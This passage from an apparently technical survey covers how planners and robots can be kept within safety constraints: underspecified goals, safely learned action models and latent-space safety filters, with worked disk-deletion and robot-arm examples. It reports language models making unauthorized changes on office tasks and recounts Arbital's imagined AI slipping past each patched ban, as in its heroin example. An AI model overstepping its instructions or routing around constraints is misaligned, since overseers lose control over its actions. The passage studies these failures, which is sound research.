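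All of these methods try to compensate for an underspecified goal, one that leaves out something the user wanted. In a second paper from 2022, on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues argue that such goals will become more common. In the past, the same people often wrote the model and the goal together, so they knew what each atom meant and which changes were possible. A user who receives a model learned from data has not gone through that work. The paper describes six situations that lead to underspecified goals:

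1. The user does not realize that a side effect can happen. Someone who writes the description of delete(f) has to think about what deletion does, but someone who receives it ready-made does not.
2. The user misunderstands what an atom refers to.
3. The user does not know which atoms exist. The model may be able to express who can read a file, but a user who is unaware of that atom won't write a constraint with it.
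4. The model has no atom for the harm.
5. The model wrongly shows the harm as impossible, so the user sees no need to rule it out.
6. The user expects the system to have common sense and to fill in what any person would take for granted.

A learned model makes the first three situations more likely. The sixth may also become more common as more untrained people use planners and as programs turn ordinary sentences into goals.

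Systems that have some common sense also exceed their instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks and checked for changes the user had not authorized. The models made such changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous tasks, but still averaged 8.4 percent on tasks where the trap was in the structure of the office data rather than in an ambiguous request.

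Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models. A person who writes a model for one task tends to include only what the task needs, whereas a general-purpose learned model may have a very large vocabulary. If that vocabulary includes an atom for a broken vase, a planner can detect that a plan breaks the vase even if the user never considered that outcome. The truck's planner could protect the animals only because the researchers had added oil to the model by hand.

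But a program that learns models provides this advantage only if it also learns effects unrelated to the task. A large vocabulary also makes a plain count of changes less useful. A realistic disk model might have atoms for log entries and time stamps, and archiving a file changes more of these than deleting it does.

Klassen and colleagues and later reviewers describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the planner treats every feature as locked unless the user is known not to mind a change. If no plan works under these locks, the planner asks the user which features it may alter. In the disk example it would have to ask, because every way of freeing space removes a file. A user who wrongly believes that the report is also on tape, and so agrees to its removal from the disk, has still permitted its destruction. The planner could also show the user several different plans to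 choose from. Users who know about an effect that is missing from the model can then avoid it, but examining the plans takes time.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Users often add a constraint only after seeing a bad plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, argued that this kind of patching tends to fail. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives the argument. If a system judges plan X best and its designers forbid X, the next-best plan is often similar to X but just outside the ban.

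Its main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. As the AI becomes more capable, it considers cocaine, then a new drug that nobody has listed, then paying people to administer heroin, then advertising it. Each patch removes one plan but doesn't change why the system preferred it.

The disk example follows the same pattern once the model has a few more actions. Suppose the model includes shred(f), which has the same effects as delete(f), and shrink(f), which replaces a file with a smaller, lower-quality version. Shrinking makes space-free true and leaves the file on the disk. The table omits the rule about notice and lists one of the shortest plans that remain after each rule.

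| Rule | A shortest plan that remains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | delete(report) | The report |
| Never use delete(report) | delete(photo) | The photo |
| Never use delete | shred(report) | The report |
| Never use delete or shred | shrink(photo) | The photo's detail |
| Always keep every file on the disk or tape | shrink(photo) | The photo's detail |
| Always keep every file intact on the disk or on tape | load-tape, archive(report), delete(report) | Nothing |

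The planner returns a shortest plan that satisfies the rules, without trying to get around them. Each of the first three bans forbids one way of causing the harm. The "always" constraint on lost files forbids the loss itself, so it excludes both delete and shred. It still allows shrink, because the formula covers only the photo's existence and the user also cared about its quality. The last rule needs a new atom, intact(f), which shrink makes false.

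Arbital lists three conditions for the argument to apply. The system has to search for whatever achieves its goal, so that blocking one solution leads it to similar ones. The domain has to be so rich that people cannot be sure they have described every similar solution. People must also be unable to state exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a designer who forbids the center square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess fails the third. Nobody can list all the good moves, but the rules define exactly what counts as winning, so a chess program does not need endless patches.

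A planner always meets the condition about search. The original disk model, which has four action descriptions, does not meet the condition about richness. The user can examine all 40 reachable states and see which are harmful. Banning delete leaves no plan. New options appear only when someone adds an action or replaces the model with a larger one, and the user then has to check whether the constraint still covers the harm.

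Arbital concludes that an AI should choose from a set of approved strategies rather than from any strategy that isn't banned. A domain file already limits a planner to the listed actions, but approving each action does not approve their combinations. For example, loading a tape, archiving a file and deleting a file are each acceptable on their own, and so is the action model that contains them.

A commenter on the page, whom the replies address as Paul, objects that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes one thing and uses improvised penalties to rule out bad solutions. He expects that advanced AI systems will not pursue explicitly written goals. His objection may hold for AI systems in general, but a PDDL planner has an explicitly written goal.

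### Side effects outside the model

No constraint over the model's atoms can help if the harmful effect is missing from the model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) starts from this case. In its main example, a robot pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way. The model includes everything the robot needs to plan its route, but not the effect on the rug.

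Saisubramanian and colleagues' first remedy is to learn the missing penalty from feedback. A person may approve or reject individual actions, interrupt the robot to correct it, or demonstrate the task. The robot can also explore, preferably in a simulator, and receive penalties. A program generalizes from this feedback to situations it has not seen, and the robot plans again with the learned penalty. The user sets how much task performance the robot may give up to avoid side effects. The task comes first, which is the opposite of the order in dont-disturb. The researchers chose this order for harms that are undesirable but not critical to safety, and they say more serious harms may require a different one.

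In simulated tests with boxes and cars, the learned penalties reduced side effects considerably. Corrections needed the least feedback, and asking about randomly chosen actions worked well after 500 questions. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about situations the person had not visited. These methods worked only if the robot's state included the relevant feature. When the researchers removed the type of floor surface from the state, the robot could not tell a push over the rug from a push over bare floor, so it received conflicting feedback about what looked like the same action.

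Their second remedy is to change the environment, which works even if the robot has no concept of a rug. The person watches a few of the robot's routes, then moves the rug, removes it or covers it with a protective sheet. The test program chose from 24 such changes and needed at most five routes to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's plan. On the disk, the equivalent would be an automatic backup outside the planner's control. Deleting the report would then be harmless, although the model still couldn't represent the reason.

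Both remedies depend on a person recognizing the harm, and feedback often comes after the damage. A rug can be cleaned, but if the program deletes the only copy of a report, the penalty it learns from that mistake can protect only other files.

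## Does the guarantee survive when the action model is learned from data?

A program can learn the action model from records of plans that people or other programs have already carried out, such as a log of everything that happened on the disk over the past year. It then doesn't have to make mistakes in order to learn from them, and nobody has to write down what each action does.

Many learning programs look for a model that is consistent with the log, meaning that it reproduces every recorded step. A consistent model can still be dangerous. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes one in which every action has the right effects but no preconditions. In the disk example, such a model predicts that archive(report) works without a tape. Without a tape, the plan "notify, archive(report), delete(report)" therefore satisfies both constraints in the model, but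 executing it destroys the report.

### Permitting only what the log establishes

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, set a stricter standard for cases where a failed plan is unacceptable. Their example is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body and cannot replan if something goes wrong. A learned model M is safe with respect to the real model M* if the following is true for every state s and every action a that M permits in s:

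- M* also permits a in s;
- M and M* give the same next state.

A safe model may forbid actions that would have worked, but it never permits one that fails or has an unexpected result.

The learning algorithm works with literals. A literal is an atom or its negation, such as archived(report) or ¬archived(report). The algorithm splits the log into steps (s, a, s′), which consist of the state before an action, the action and the state after it. For each action, it does the following:

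1. Start with every literal as a precondition and with no effects.
2. For each recorded step, remove the preconditions that were false in s.
3. Add as an effect every literal that is true in s′ but was false in s.

At the start, the preconditions include both archived(report) and ¬archived(report), so no state satisfies them. An action that never appears in the log therefore stays unavailable.

The resulting model is safe for two reasons. First, the algorithm never removes a real precondition, because a real precondition was true every time someone carried out the action. Second, the algorithm can miss a real effect only if the literal was already true before every recorded use of the action. The literal then remains a precondition, so the model permits the action only where the missing effect would change nothing. For example, if every recorded deletion took place on a disk that already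 had free space, the model will not list space-free as an effect of deletion. But it will require space-free beforehand, so it will correctly predict that space is free afterwards.

### Three deletions

Stern and Juba's version learns about delete(report) and delete(photo) separately. SAM learning, by Juba and colleagues, combines the evidence for both to learn the general description of delete(f). It uses only the literals that concern f or no file at all, which for the disk means five atoms and ten literals.

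Suppose the log contains three deletions from different occasions, each on a disk with no free space. After each deletion, the file is no longer on the disk and there is free space.

| Deletion | State beforehand | Preconditions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| First | File on tape, tape loaded, notice sent | exists(f), archived(f), tape-loaded, notified, ¬space-free |
| Second | File on tape, tape loaded, no notice | exists(f), archived(f), tape-loaded, ¬space-free |
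| Third | File not on tape, no tape loaded, no notice | exists(f), ¬space-free |

The first deletion is enough to learn both effects. After the second, the planner still cannot delete a file that isn't on tape. This restriction only reflects the habits of the people in the log, though it resembles the user's rule about lost files. The third deletion, in which someone lost a file, removes the restriction. The one-step plan delete(report) is then available again, and the user needs the constraint to rule it out.

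Of the two preconditions left, exists(f) is real and ¬space-free is a coincidence. It prevents the planner from deleting a second file, because the first deletion frees space. The planner therefore cannot use this plan:

notify, load-tape, archive(report), archive(photo), delete(report), delete(photo)

The plan would work and satisfies both constraints, but nobody has recorded a deletion on a disk with free space. If the planner knows the other three actions fully, it can reach 30 of the original 40 states. The ten it cannot reach are those in which both files are off the disk. One recorded deletion on a disk with free space would make them reachable.

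### Why trajectory constraints carry over

The proof by induction for handwritten models requires each action in the plan to have exactly its predicted effects. A safe model guarantees this for every action it permits. Therefore, if a trajectory constraint uses only the model's atoms, a plan that satisfies it in a safe model also satisfies it in the world.

This conclusion is an inference from the definition. Neither Stern and Juba nor Juba and colleagues draw it for trajectory constraints. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) come closest, in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*. They justify the word "safe" partly by noting that a planner can use a safely learned model to enforce more conventional kinds of safety, with assurance that these "will carry over to the actual execution".

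The inference works in one direction only. If no plan in the learned model satisfies the constraint, there may still be one in the world. Stern and Juba show how to calculate the probability that a solution exists when the planner finds none. If 90 percent of problems are solvable and the learned model misses 5 percent of those, then about 31 percent of the problems on which the planner finds nothing do have a solution. When the planner finds nothing, the cause may therefore be too little data in the log rather than the constraint.

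### What the log and the world have to be like

With a handwritten model, the guarantee depends on a person having listed every effect. Safe learning replaces this assumption with three others:

- **Given atoms.** Someone has chosen the atoms, and the log describes every state in terms of them.
- **Correct observation.** The log has the right value for every atom before and after each action.

- **A fixed set of actions.** Each action still does what it did when the log was made.

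The planner still needs a deterministic world in which nothing else interferes, the correct initial state, and atoms that cover what the user cares about. Learning the action model does not make up for anything the user leaves out of the goal.

One wrong entry in the log can make the model unsafe. Suppose the log wrongly shows the tape drive as empty before and after a successful copy. The algorithm removes tape-loaded from the preconditions of archive(f), and the plan that copies without a tape becomes valid. It is also shorter than any correct plan that satisfies both constraints, so a planner that finds the shortest plan will return it.

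An unreliable tape drive makes the world nondeterministic. If the log shows one copy that worked and another that left nothing on the tape, SAM learning still predicts that every copy works, because it adds effects and never removes them. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) presents VSLAM, a program that can detect this conflict because it keeps track of every action model that fits the log. Here no model fits, so the user can conclude that the log contains errors or that the domain is not of the assumed kind. But VSLAM can't detect that the drive is unreliable if every recorded copy happened to work.

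Combining evidence from different files also requires assuming that an action affects only the objects it names. Deleting the report violates this assumption if the photo is a link to data inside the report. Stern and Juba's original version can learn that the specific action delete(report) also removes the photo, provided this always happens. SAM learning cannot record that effect, because the general description of delete(f) mentions only one file.

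### How many recorded plans are enough

The amount of data doesn't affect safety. Even an empty log gives a safe model, though one with no usable actions. More data lets the planner solve more problems.

Juba and colleagues calculate how many recorded plans make it likely that the learned model can solve most new problems. Let ε be the share of solvable problems that the model may miss, and δ the chance that it misses more. Then it is enough to have

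m ≥ (1/ε) · (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

recorded plans, where N is the number of ways to combine an action with an atom that could appear in its description. For the disk, N is 16: five atoms each for archive(f) and delete(f), and three each for notify and load-tape, which involve no file. With ε and δ both at 5 percent, the formula gives 764 plans.

The proof counts the possible models. Each of the N combinations can appear in the preconditions as an atom, as its negation or not at all, and likewise in the effects, so there are 3²ᴺ models. If a model would miss more than a fraction ε of the problems, the chance that m recorded plans all fit it is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The formula gives an m large enough that these chances add up to at most δ over all the models.

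The formula does not depend on the number of files, so 764 plans are also enough for a disk with fifty files. Stern and Juba's earlier bound, which treats every grounded action separately, gives about 2,500 plans for two files and about 325,000 for fifty.

Far fewer plans were enough in tests on twelve competition domains. Juba and colleagues recovered the correct model from a single plan in eleven domains and from two plans in the other. One plan can contain dozens of steps, and each step is evidence. But the researchers stopped when the learned model matched the real one, and a user without the real model cannot tell when that has happened.

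The bound also assumes that new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones, and a new constraint can break this assumption. If the people whose actions were logged freed space by deleting files and never used the tape drive, the log contains no evidence about what archive(f) does. A planner using the learned model may solve nearly every problem of the old kind, but it will find no plan once the user forbids losing files. Stern and Juba's planner cannot try the tape drive to learn what it does, because it rules out any action that might fail, so the evidence has to come from someone else.

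### Learning from failures, conditions and numbers

Aineto and Scala's program can also use failed attempts. After the three deletions in the table, delete(f) may require both exists(f) and ¬space-free, only one of them, or neither. Suppose someone then tries to delete a missing file while the disk is full, and the command fails. Since ¬space-free was true, the command must have failed because exists(f) was false. So exists(f) is a precondition, but ¬space-free may or may not be one.

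VSLAM builds two models from those that remain. The sound model permits only what all the remaining models permit, which makes it safe in Stern and Juba's sense, while the complete model permits whatever at least one of them permits. The complete model's plans may fail, but if it has no plan for a problem, the real model has none either. The same should be true under a trajectory constraint, because every real trajectory is also possible in the complete model. If a planner finds no plan, the user could therefore use the complete model to check whether the constraint is really impossible to satisfy. In tests on four domains, the complete model was generally more accurate at first, but the sound model later overtook it.

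Mordoch and colleagues extend safe learning to effects that occur only under some condition. Their example is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. Learning such effects safely may take exponentially many observations, so the user must limit in advance how many literals a condition can contain. The algorithm also assumes that each effect of an action has only one possible condition. If the log leaves several candidates for that condition, the model permits the action only where all the candidates are true, where none of them is, or where the effect is already true. Mordoch and colleagues also describe an extension to effects on objects that the action doesn't name, which could cover the linked photo if the log records which files are links.

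*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) does the same for quantities such as file sizes. Its basic algorithm, N-SAM, makes an action available only if there are more independent observations of it than numeric variables to consider. If deletion involved the file's size and the free space, N-SAM would need three observations that don't lie on a straight line. An improved version, N-SAM*, can make an action available after a single observation and still guarantees safety. Both versions must deal with numerical imprecision in the data.

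Random errors in the log weaken the guarantee. Juba and colleagues believe their method could tolerate these errors if the error rate is known for each atom or is the same for all of them. The model would then be safe only with high probability. If the world is also random, and the error rates are unknown and differ between atoms, they think learning a safe model is impossible however long the log is.

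Missing observations are a separate problem. In *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models*, Amir and Chang (2008) compute a formula that covers every action model that fits an incomplete record of a deterministic domain, but a planner would still need a single model. The fast versions of their method need further assumptions, for example that every recorded action succeeded.

### Learning without given atoms

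Several recent methods need less information about the atoms or the actions. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) describes a method for learning from logs that omit some of the objects an action involves. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for instance, the log may contain the move "up" without naming the tile that moved. SIFT, an earlier algorithm by the same group, needs only sequences of actions, and invents atoms that explain which actions can follow which. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) combines the two approaches and determines how much of the state has to be visible.

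Their theorems give conditions under which the learned domain is equivalent to the real one, including that the recorded sequences are sufficiently varied. With too few sequences, the learned model may still permit an action that fails, even if more sequences would eventually make it correct. Stern and Juba's guarantee, by contrast, applies after any number of observations.

Invented atoms may also omit a property that the constraint refers to. No action on the disk requires archived(f), so whether a file is on tape never affects which commands can follow. A model with this atom therefore allows exactly the same sequences of commands as a model without it, and no algorithm can discover the atom from those sequences alone. But the user needs the atom to state that no file may be lost.

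Other researchers use neural networks or probabilities, which cope better with noise. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) train a network to find the preconditions and effects of actions, as well as the objects involved. Like SAM learning, their method favors the most restrictive preconditions that fit the data, but through a training objective rather than a rule with a proof. The atoms are still given, and every state is fully observed. The paper describes this as a step towards learning from images.

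Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, point out that a single faulty observation can make an elimination method discard the correct description. Their program instead lowers the probability of a description that makes a wrong prediction, and returns the most probable one at the end. To learn quickly, it chooses actions for which the remaining descriptions predict different outcomes. A robot wiping plates can learn this way that a dirty sponge makes a plate dirtier. On the disk, the same strategy could lead the program to delete a file in order to learn what deletion does.

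*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a learner that receives a series of pictures, the actions between them and a symbolic description of the final state. It has to estimate both what the earlier pictures show and what the actions do, so it produces a probability for each possible course of events. A planner could require a high probability that every file is safe, but this is a weaker guarantee than safe learning gives. If each of fifty files has a 99 percent chance of being on the disk or the tape, and the errors are independent, the chance that none is missing is only about 60 percent.

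## Can a constraint restrict a planner whose world model is a neural network?

The learned action models above still consist of atoms, preconditions and effects, so a user can write formulas about them. Many robots instead plan with a world model that is a neural network trained on camera images and records of the robot's movements. This model has no atom for "the rice has spilled". It represents a situation as a latent state, a list of numbers computed from the robot's observations. In one of the models below, the list has 98,304 numbers. Nobody knows which combinations of these numbers mean that the rice has spilled, so a PDDL constraint has nothing to refer to.

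Each part of the constraint has a learned substitute.

| In a PDDL problem | In a latent world model |
|---|---|
| The state, a set of true atoms | The latent state z, which an encoder computes from images and other sensor readings |
| The effects of an action | Learned dynamics f(z, a), which predict the next latent state |
| The forbidden formula | A failure classifier ℓ(z), whose output is negative for states that look like failures |
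| The added precondition that blocks an action | A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces those it predicts will lead to failure |

The substitutes let a user forbid events that are hard to define in a formula. A formula for "sweets have fallen out of the bag" would need the shape of a soft bag and the position of every sweet, but anyone can recognize the spill in a picture. But everything in the right-hand column is an approximation fitted to data, which is a disadvantage.

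### Shielding, with a model that someone trusts

An older method keeps the formula and the handwritten model, and lets a neural network choose the actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed it for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A second program, the shield, either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

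To build a shield, the user supplies three things:

- a safety rule in temporal logic;
- an abstraction, which is a finite automaton that allows everything the environment might do, as far as the rule is concerned;
- a labelling function, which turns each real state into the labels that the automaton reads.

A program then solves a game between the agent and the environment, much like the game used in planning with nondeterministic effects. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still obey the rule afterwards, whatever the environment does.

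Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a tank that holds up to 100 liters of hot water. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Modeled as a game, the problem has 602 states. The solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters before the valve may close again.

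The shield works however badly the agent has learned, because it depends on the abstraction and not on what happens inside the agent. If a burst pipe pushed in 3 liters per second, the tank could overflow from 93 liters. When the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the agent wins the game by definition, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

### The latent safety filter, step by step

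In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replace both the abstraction and the formula with trained networks. Their main example is a robot arm that handles an open bag of sweets and must not spill any.

First they train the failure classifier on images that people have labeled as safe or as failures. Training pushes ℓ(z) above a small positive number for safe images and below the negative of that number for failures. The classifier detects a spill only after it has happened, which is too late to prevent it, because once the robot has yanked up the bottom of the bag, the sweets will spill whatever it does next.

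The second step therefore computes a safety value V(z), which is negative if the robot can no longer avoid a failure. States of this kind resemble the traps that Steinmetz and colleagues' planner looks for. The value satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }.

The maximum reflects the assumption that the robot will take the safest available action. The minimum is set by the worst moment of the resulting trajectory, so a single failure makes the value negative.

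In the last step, the filter checks an action a proposed by a person or a program. It predicts the next latent state, f(z, a), and computes that state's value. If the value is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out a. Otherwise, the filter overrides a, and the robot carries out the action with the highest value.

The calculation is easy to do by hand for two steps. Suppose the robot can only pull fast or slowly, and the classifier gives these outputs:

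| Actions so far | Predicted situation | ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| none | bag lies on the table | 0.9 |
| fast | bag swings, nothing has spilled | 0.5 |
| slow | bag is slightly raised | 0.7 |
| fast, fast | sweets on the table | −0.8 |
| fast, slow | sweets on the table | −0.6 |
| slow, fast | sweets on the table | −0.8 |
| slow, slow | bag hangs upright | 0.6 |

The calculation stops after two actions, so the last four states have V = ℓ. Working backwards gives

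- V(swinging) = min{0.5, max(−0.8, −0.6)} = −0.6;
- V(raised) = min{0.7, max(−0.8, 0.6)} = 0.6;
- V(on the table) = min{0.9, max(−0.6, 0.6)} = 0.6.

If someone proposes a fast pull with ε = 0.3, the filter finds a value of −0.6 and switches to a slow pull. The classifier alone would have allowed the fast pull because it outputs 0.5 for the swinging bag.

A real latent state has far too many possible values for an exact calculation, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The robot does not have to spill anything during this stage. To make the learning converge, they use a discounted version of the equation:

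V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }, with γ below 1.

Discounting reduces the effect of distant failures on the value. With γ = 0.9, the swinging bag has a value of 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · (−0.6) = −0.49. If the classifier's output stayed at 0.5 all the way to an unavoidable spill, the value would be positive eight steps before the spill. A threshold of 0.3 would still reject states up to 16 steps before the spill, and a γ closer to 1 would extend that range.

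### How well the filter works

Nakamura and colleagues first used a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, because they could also compute the exact answer for this problem. They trained the world model on 2,000 random drives, with only images and headings as observations. From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the learned safety policy avoided it in 240 cases, and a policy given the car's true position avoided it in 246. When the researchers left right turns out of the training data, the filter treated a collision as unavoidable if only a right turn could have prevented it.

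Next, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. It knocked one over in 36 percent of 50 attempts without a filter, and in 20 percent with the filter. In one recording, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

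For the real bag of sweets, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were spills. They then trained a deliberately bad control program on lifts by the closed end of the bag. The filter reduced this program's spills by 63.6 percent over 15 runs, but the robot still spilled sweets in about a quarter of the runs.

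So the filter helps, but unlike a planner with a PDDL constraint, it can fail even in its own model because its value is approximate. Nakamura and colleagues add that even an exact solution's assurance would be only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

### Facts missing from the latent state

Unlike a PDDL model, a latent state has no list of atoms that a user can check for omissions. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built two tasks in which an ordinary camera does not show what matters for safety.

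In the first, a robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. One filter used a world model trained on color images, and another also had images from a thermal camera. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the color-only filter failed to lift it in 85 percent of them.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem. A simple classifier could tell overheated wax from safe wax in the color images with 87 percent accuracy, but most of the examples were safe, so always answering "safe" would also have scored well. Kim and colleagues instead estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety the images remove, and got 22 percent for color images and 80 percent for thermal ones.

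As a partial remedy, they trained a model that receives only color images but must also predict the thermal images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. The filter had apparently learned that lifting helps, but it still could not detect when the wax was getting too hot, so it tended to act early and at widely varying temperatures. The remedy also requires someone to know beforehand that temperature matters.

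In the second task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether one is about to happen. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the color-only model gave a spill probability below 20 percent to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once.

Here Kim and colleagues left the model unchanged and used conformal calibration to change the threshold. They looked up the probability the model had predicted for each of the 50 recorded spills, then set the threshold so low that only about 12 percent would have passed. If new cases are exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of old and new cases is equally likely, the filter will also let through about 12 percent of new spills.

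In new trials, both filters let the robot pour from a full bottle 14 percent of the time, close to the target. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed it in 60 percent of trials and the color-only filter in 18 percent. Calibration had made the color-only filter about as safe as the other by making it block most pours, whether the bottle was full or empty.

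### A constraint given as a picture

To forbid something new, a PDDL user adds a formula, whereas the user of a latent safety filter would have to label new images and train a new classifier and value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user give the filter an image of the forbidden situation at run time.

The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z꜀. The filter then treats a state as a failure if its similarity to z꜀ exceeds a threshold set by conformal calibration. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the forbidden picture, so the value function learns to avoid whichever one it receives.

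Agrawal and colleagues tested this on the simulated car with 50 different pictures. The safety policy succeeded from 92.4 percent of the starting points where it was possible to keep the car safe, compared with 90.8 percent for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. They then had a real robot sweep chocolates across a table in 30 runs, each with its own forbidden region. In under 2 percent of recorded states, the chocolates were closer to the region than the threshold allowed.

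But a picture does not show which of its features the user objects to. A photo of chocolates in the left corner could mean no chocolates there, nothing there, or no chocolates anywhere on the table. Agrawal and colleagues decide which features matter beforehand, by training a small network to compare pictures by the positions of the objects, so the user can choose a new region at run time but not a new kind of harm. When they left that network out of the car test and compared raw latent states, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) fell from 94 to 76 percent.

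The calibration guarantees that the similarity measure detects a chosen share of the situations the user would call failures, if they resemble the calibration pairs. This guarantee does not cover the value function, whose errors the researchers assume are small. The method also assumes that the world model's training data included the forbidden picture.

### When the predictions are wrong

If the learned dynamics are wrong, the filter may classify an unsafe action as safe because it predicts the wrong result. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The existing filters react too late, and the car hits an obstacle.

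One of those filters trains several networks and becomes more cautious when their predictions differ. On the slippery floor the predictions hardly differ, because all the networks learned from drives on normal ground and make the same mistake.

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the prediction error at each step by comparing the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent errors to calculate a radius that should contain most future errors. It then looks for the lowest safety value within that radius of its next prediction and bases its decision on that value. When the car reaches the slippery zone, the errors grow and increase the radius, so the filter steers the car away in time.

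Their theorem limits how often the true error exceeds the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which this happens is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ),

where T is the number of steps, λ is the speed of adaptation, and the user chooses the three α's. If α and α_traj are both 10 percent and λ is 0.05, the limit is 39 percent of the steps in a run of 100 and about 22 percent in a run of 1,000.

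The theorem bounds prediction errors, not collisions. It assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, because the filter uses those runs to cap the radius. If none of them included a slippery floor, the assumption fails on slippery floors, the case the method is meant for, although the filter may still work there. The comparison is also between latent states, so it cannot detect errors about anything those states omit.

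### Guarantees with a probability

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a classical planner can establish about a whole plan. Its method plans a trajectory together with a tube around it, rather than correcting actions one by one. The tube should contain every latent state that the real system could reach, and the planner accepts a plan only if the entire tube is safe.

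Nath and colleagues set the size of the tube by conformal calibration. They measure the dynamics model's errors on held-out transitions and choose a bound that a new error will exceed only with a small probability. To keep the total risk for a plan of T steps below δ, they allow each step a risk of δ/T. For a plan of 20 steps with a total risk of 5 percent, that is 0.25 percent per step. Their formula then requires at least 399 held-out transitions. With fewer, the bound is infinite and the planner can't certify anything.

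They also calibrate the classifier by raising its threshold until it catches the chosen share of held-out violations. A third calibrated set keeps the tube within the region the data cover.

The method guarantees that the real latent states stay in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the errors during execution are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues try to make this assumption plausible by collecting the calibration data from varied runs with random starting points and goals. A safely learned PDDL model needs no such assumption about the log it was learned from.

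### Filters that block too much

Any safety filter can meet a limit on accepted hazards by refusing almost everything. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much of this refusal the latent state makes unavoidable.

Mootz and colleagues sort recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to refuse the hazard. The overlap is the share of all safe transitions that lie in a cell with a hazard. They prove that such a per-cell filter must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions if it accepts no recorded hazard.

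In their experiment, a ball rolls through a maze where a block, visible to the camera, appears at a random place. They compared three latent states as inputs to the filter. The first comes from the planner's model, which was trained only to predict. The second comes from the same model with safety labels added to its training, and the third comes from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept 2 percent of hazards.

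| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Planner's, trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The last two columns show that a low average does not guarantee a low rate for each kind of hazard. The filter on the planner's latent state stays within its 2 percent limit overall, but it accepts about one in seven of the hazards that the block causes. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, it never refused the dangerous action while allowing the safe one, because the encoder does not keep the block in the latent state even though it is in the image.

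Mootz and colleagues also ran the planner with each filter. Without a filter, it reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all runs ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the filter on the separate encoder, it reached just as many goals, and only 6 percent of runs ended against a wall and 1 percent against the block. With the filter on its own latent state, it touched the walls even less but reached only 39 percent of the goals. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model.

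### Who decides that a state is safe?

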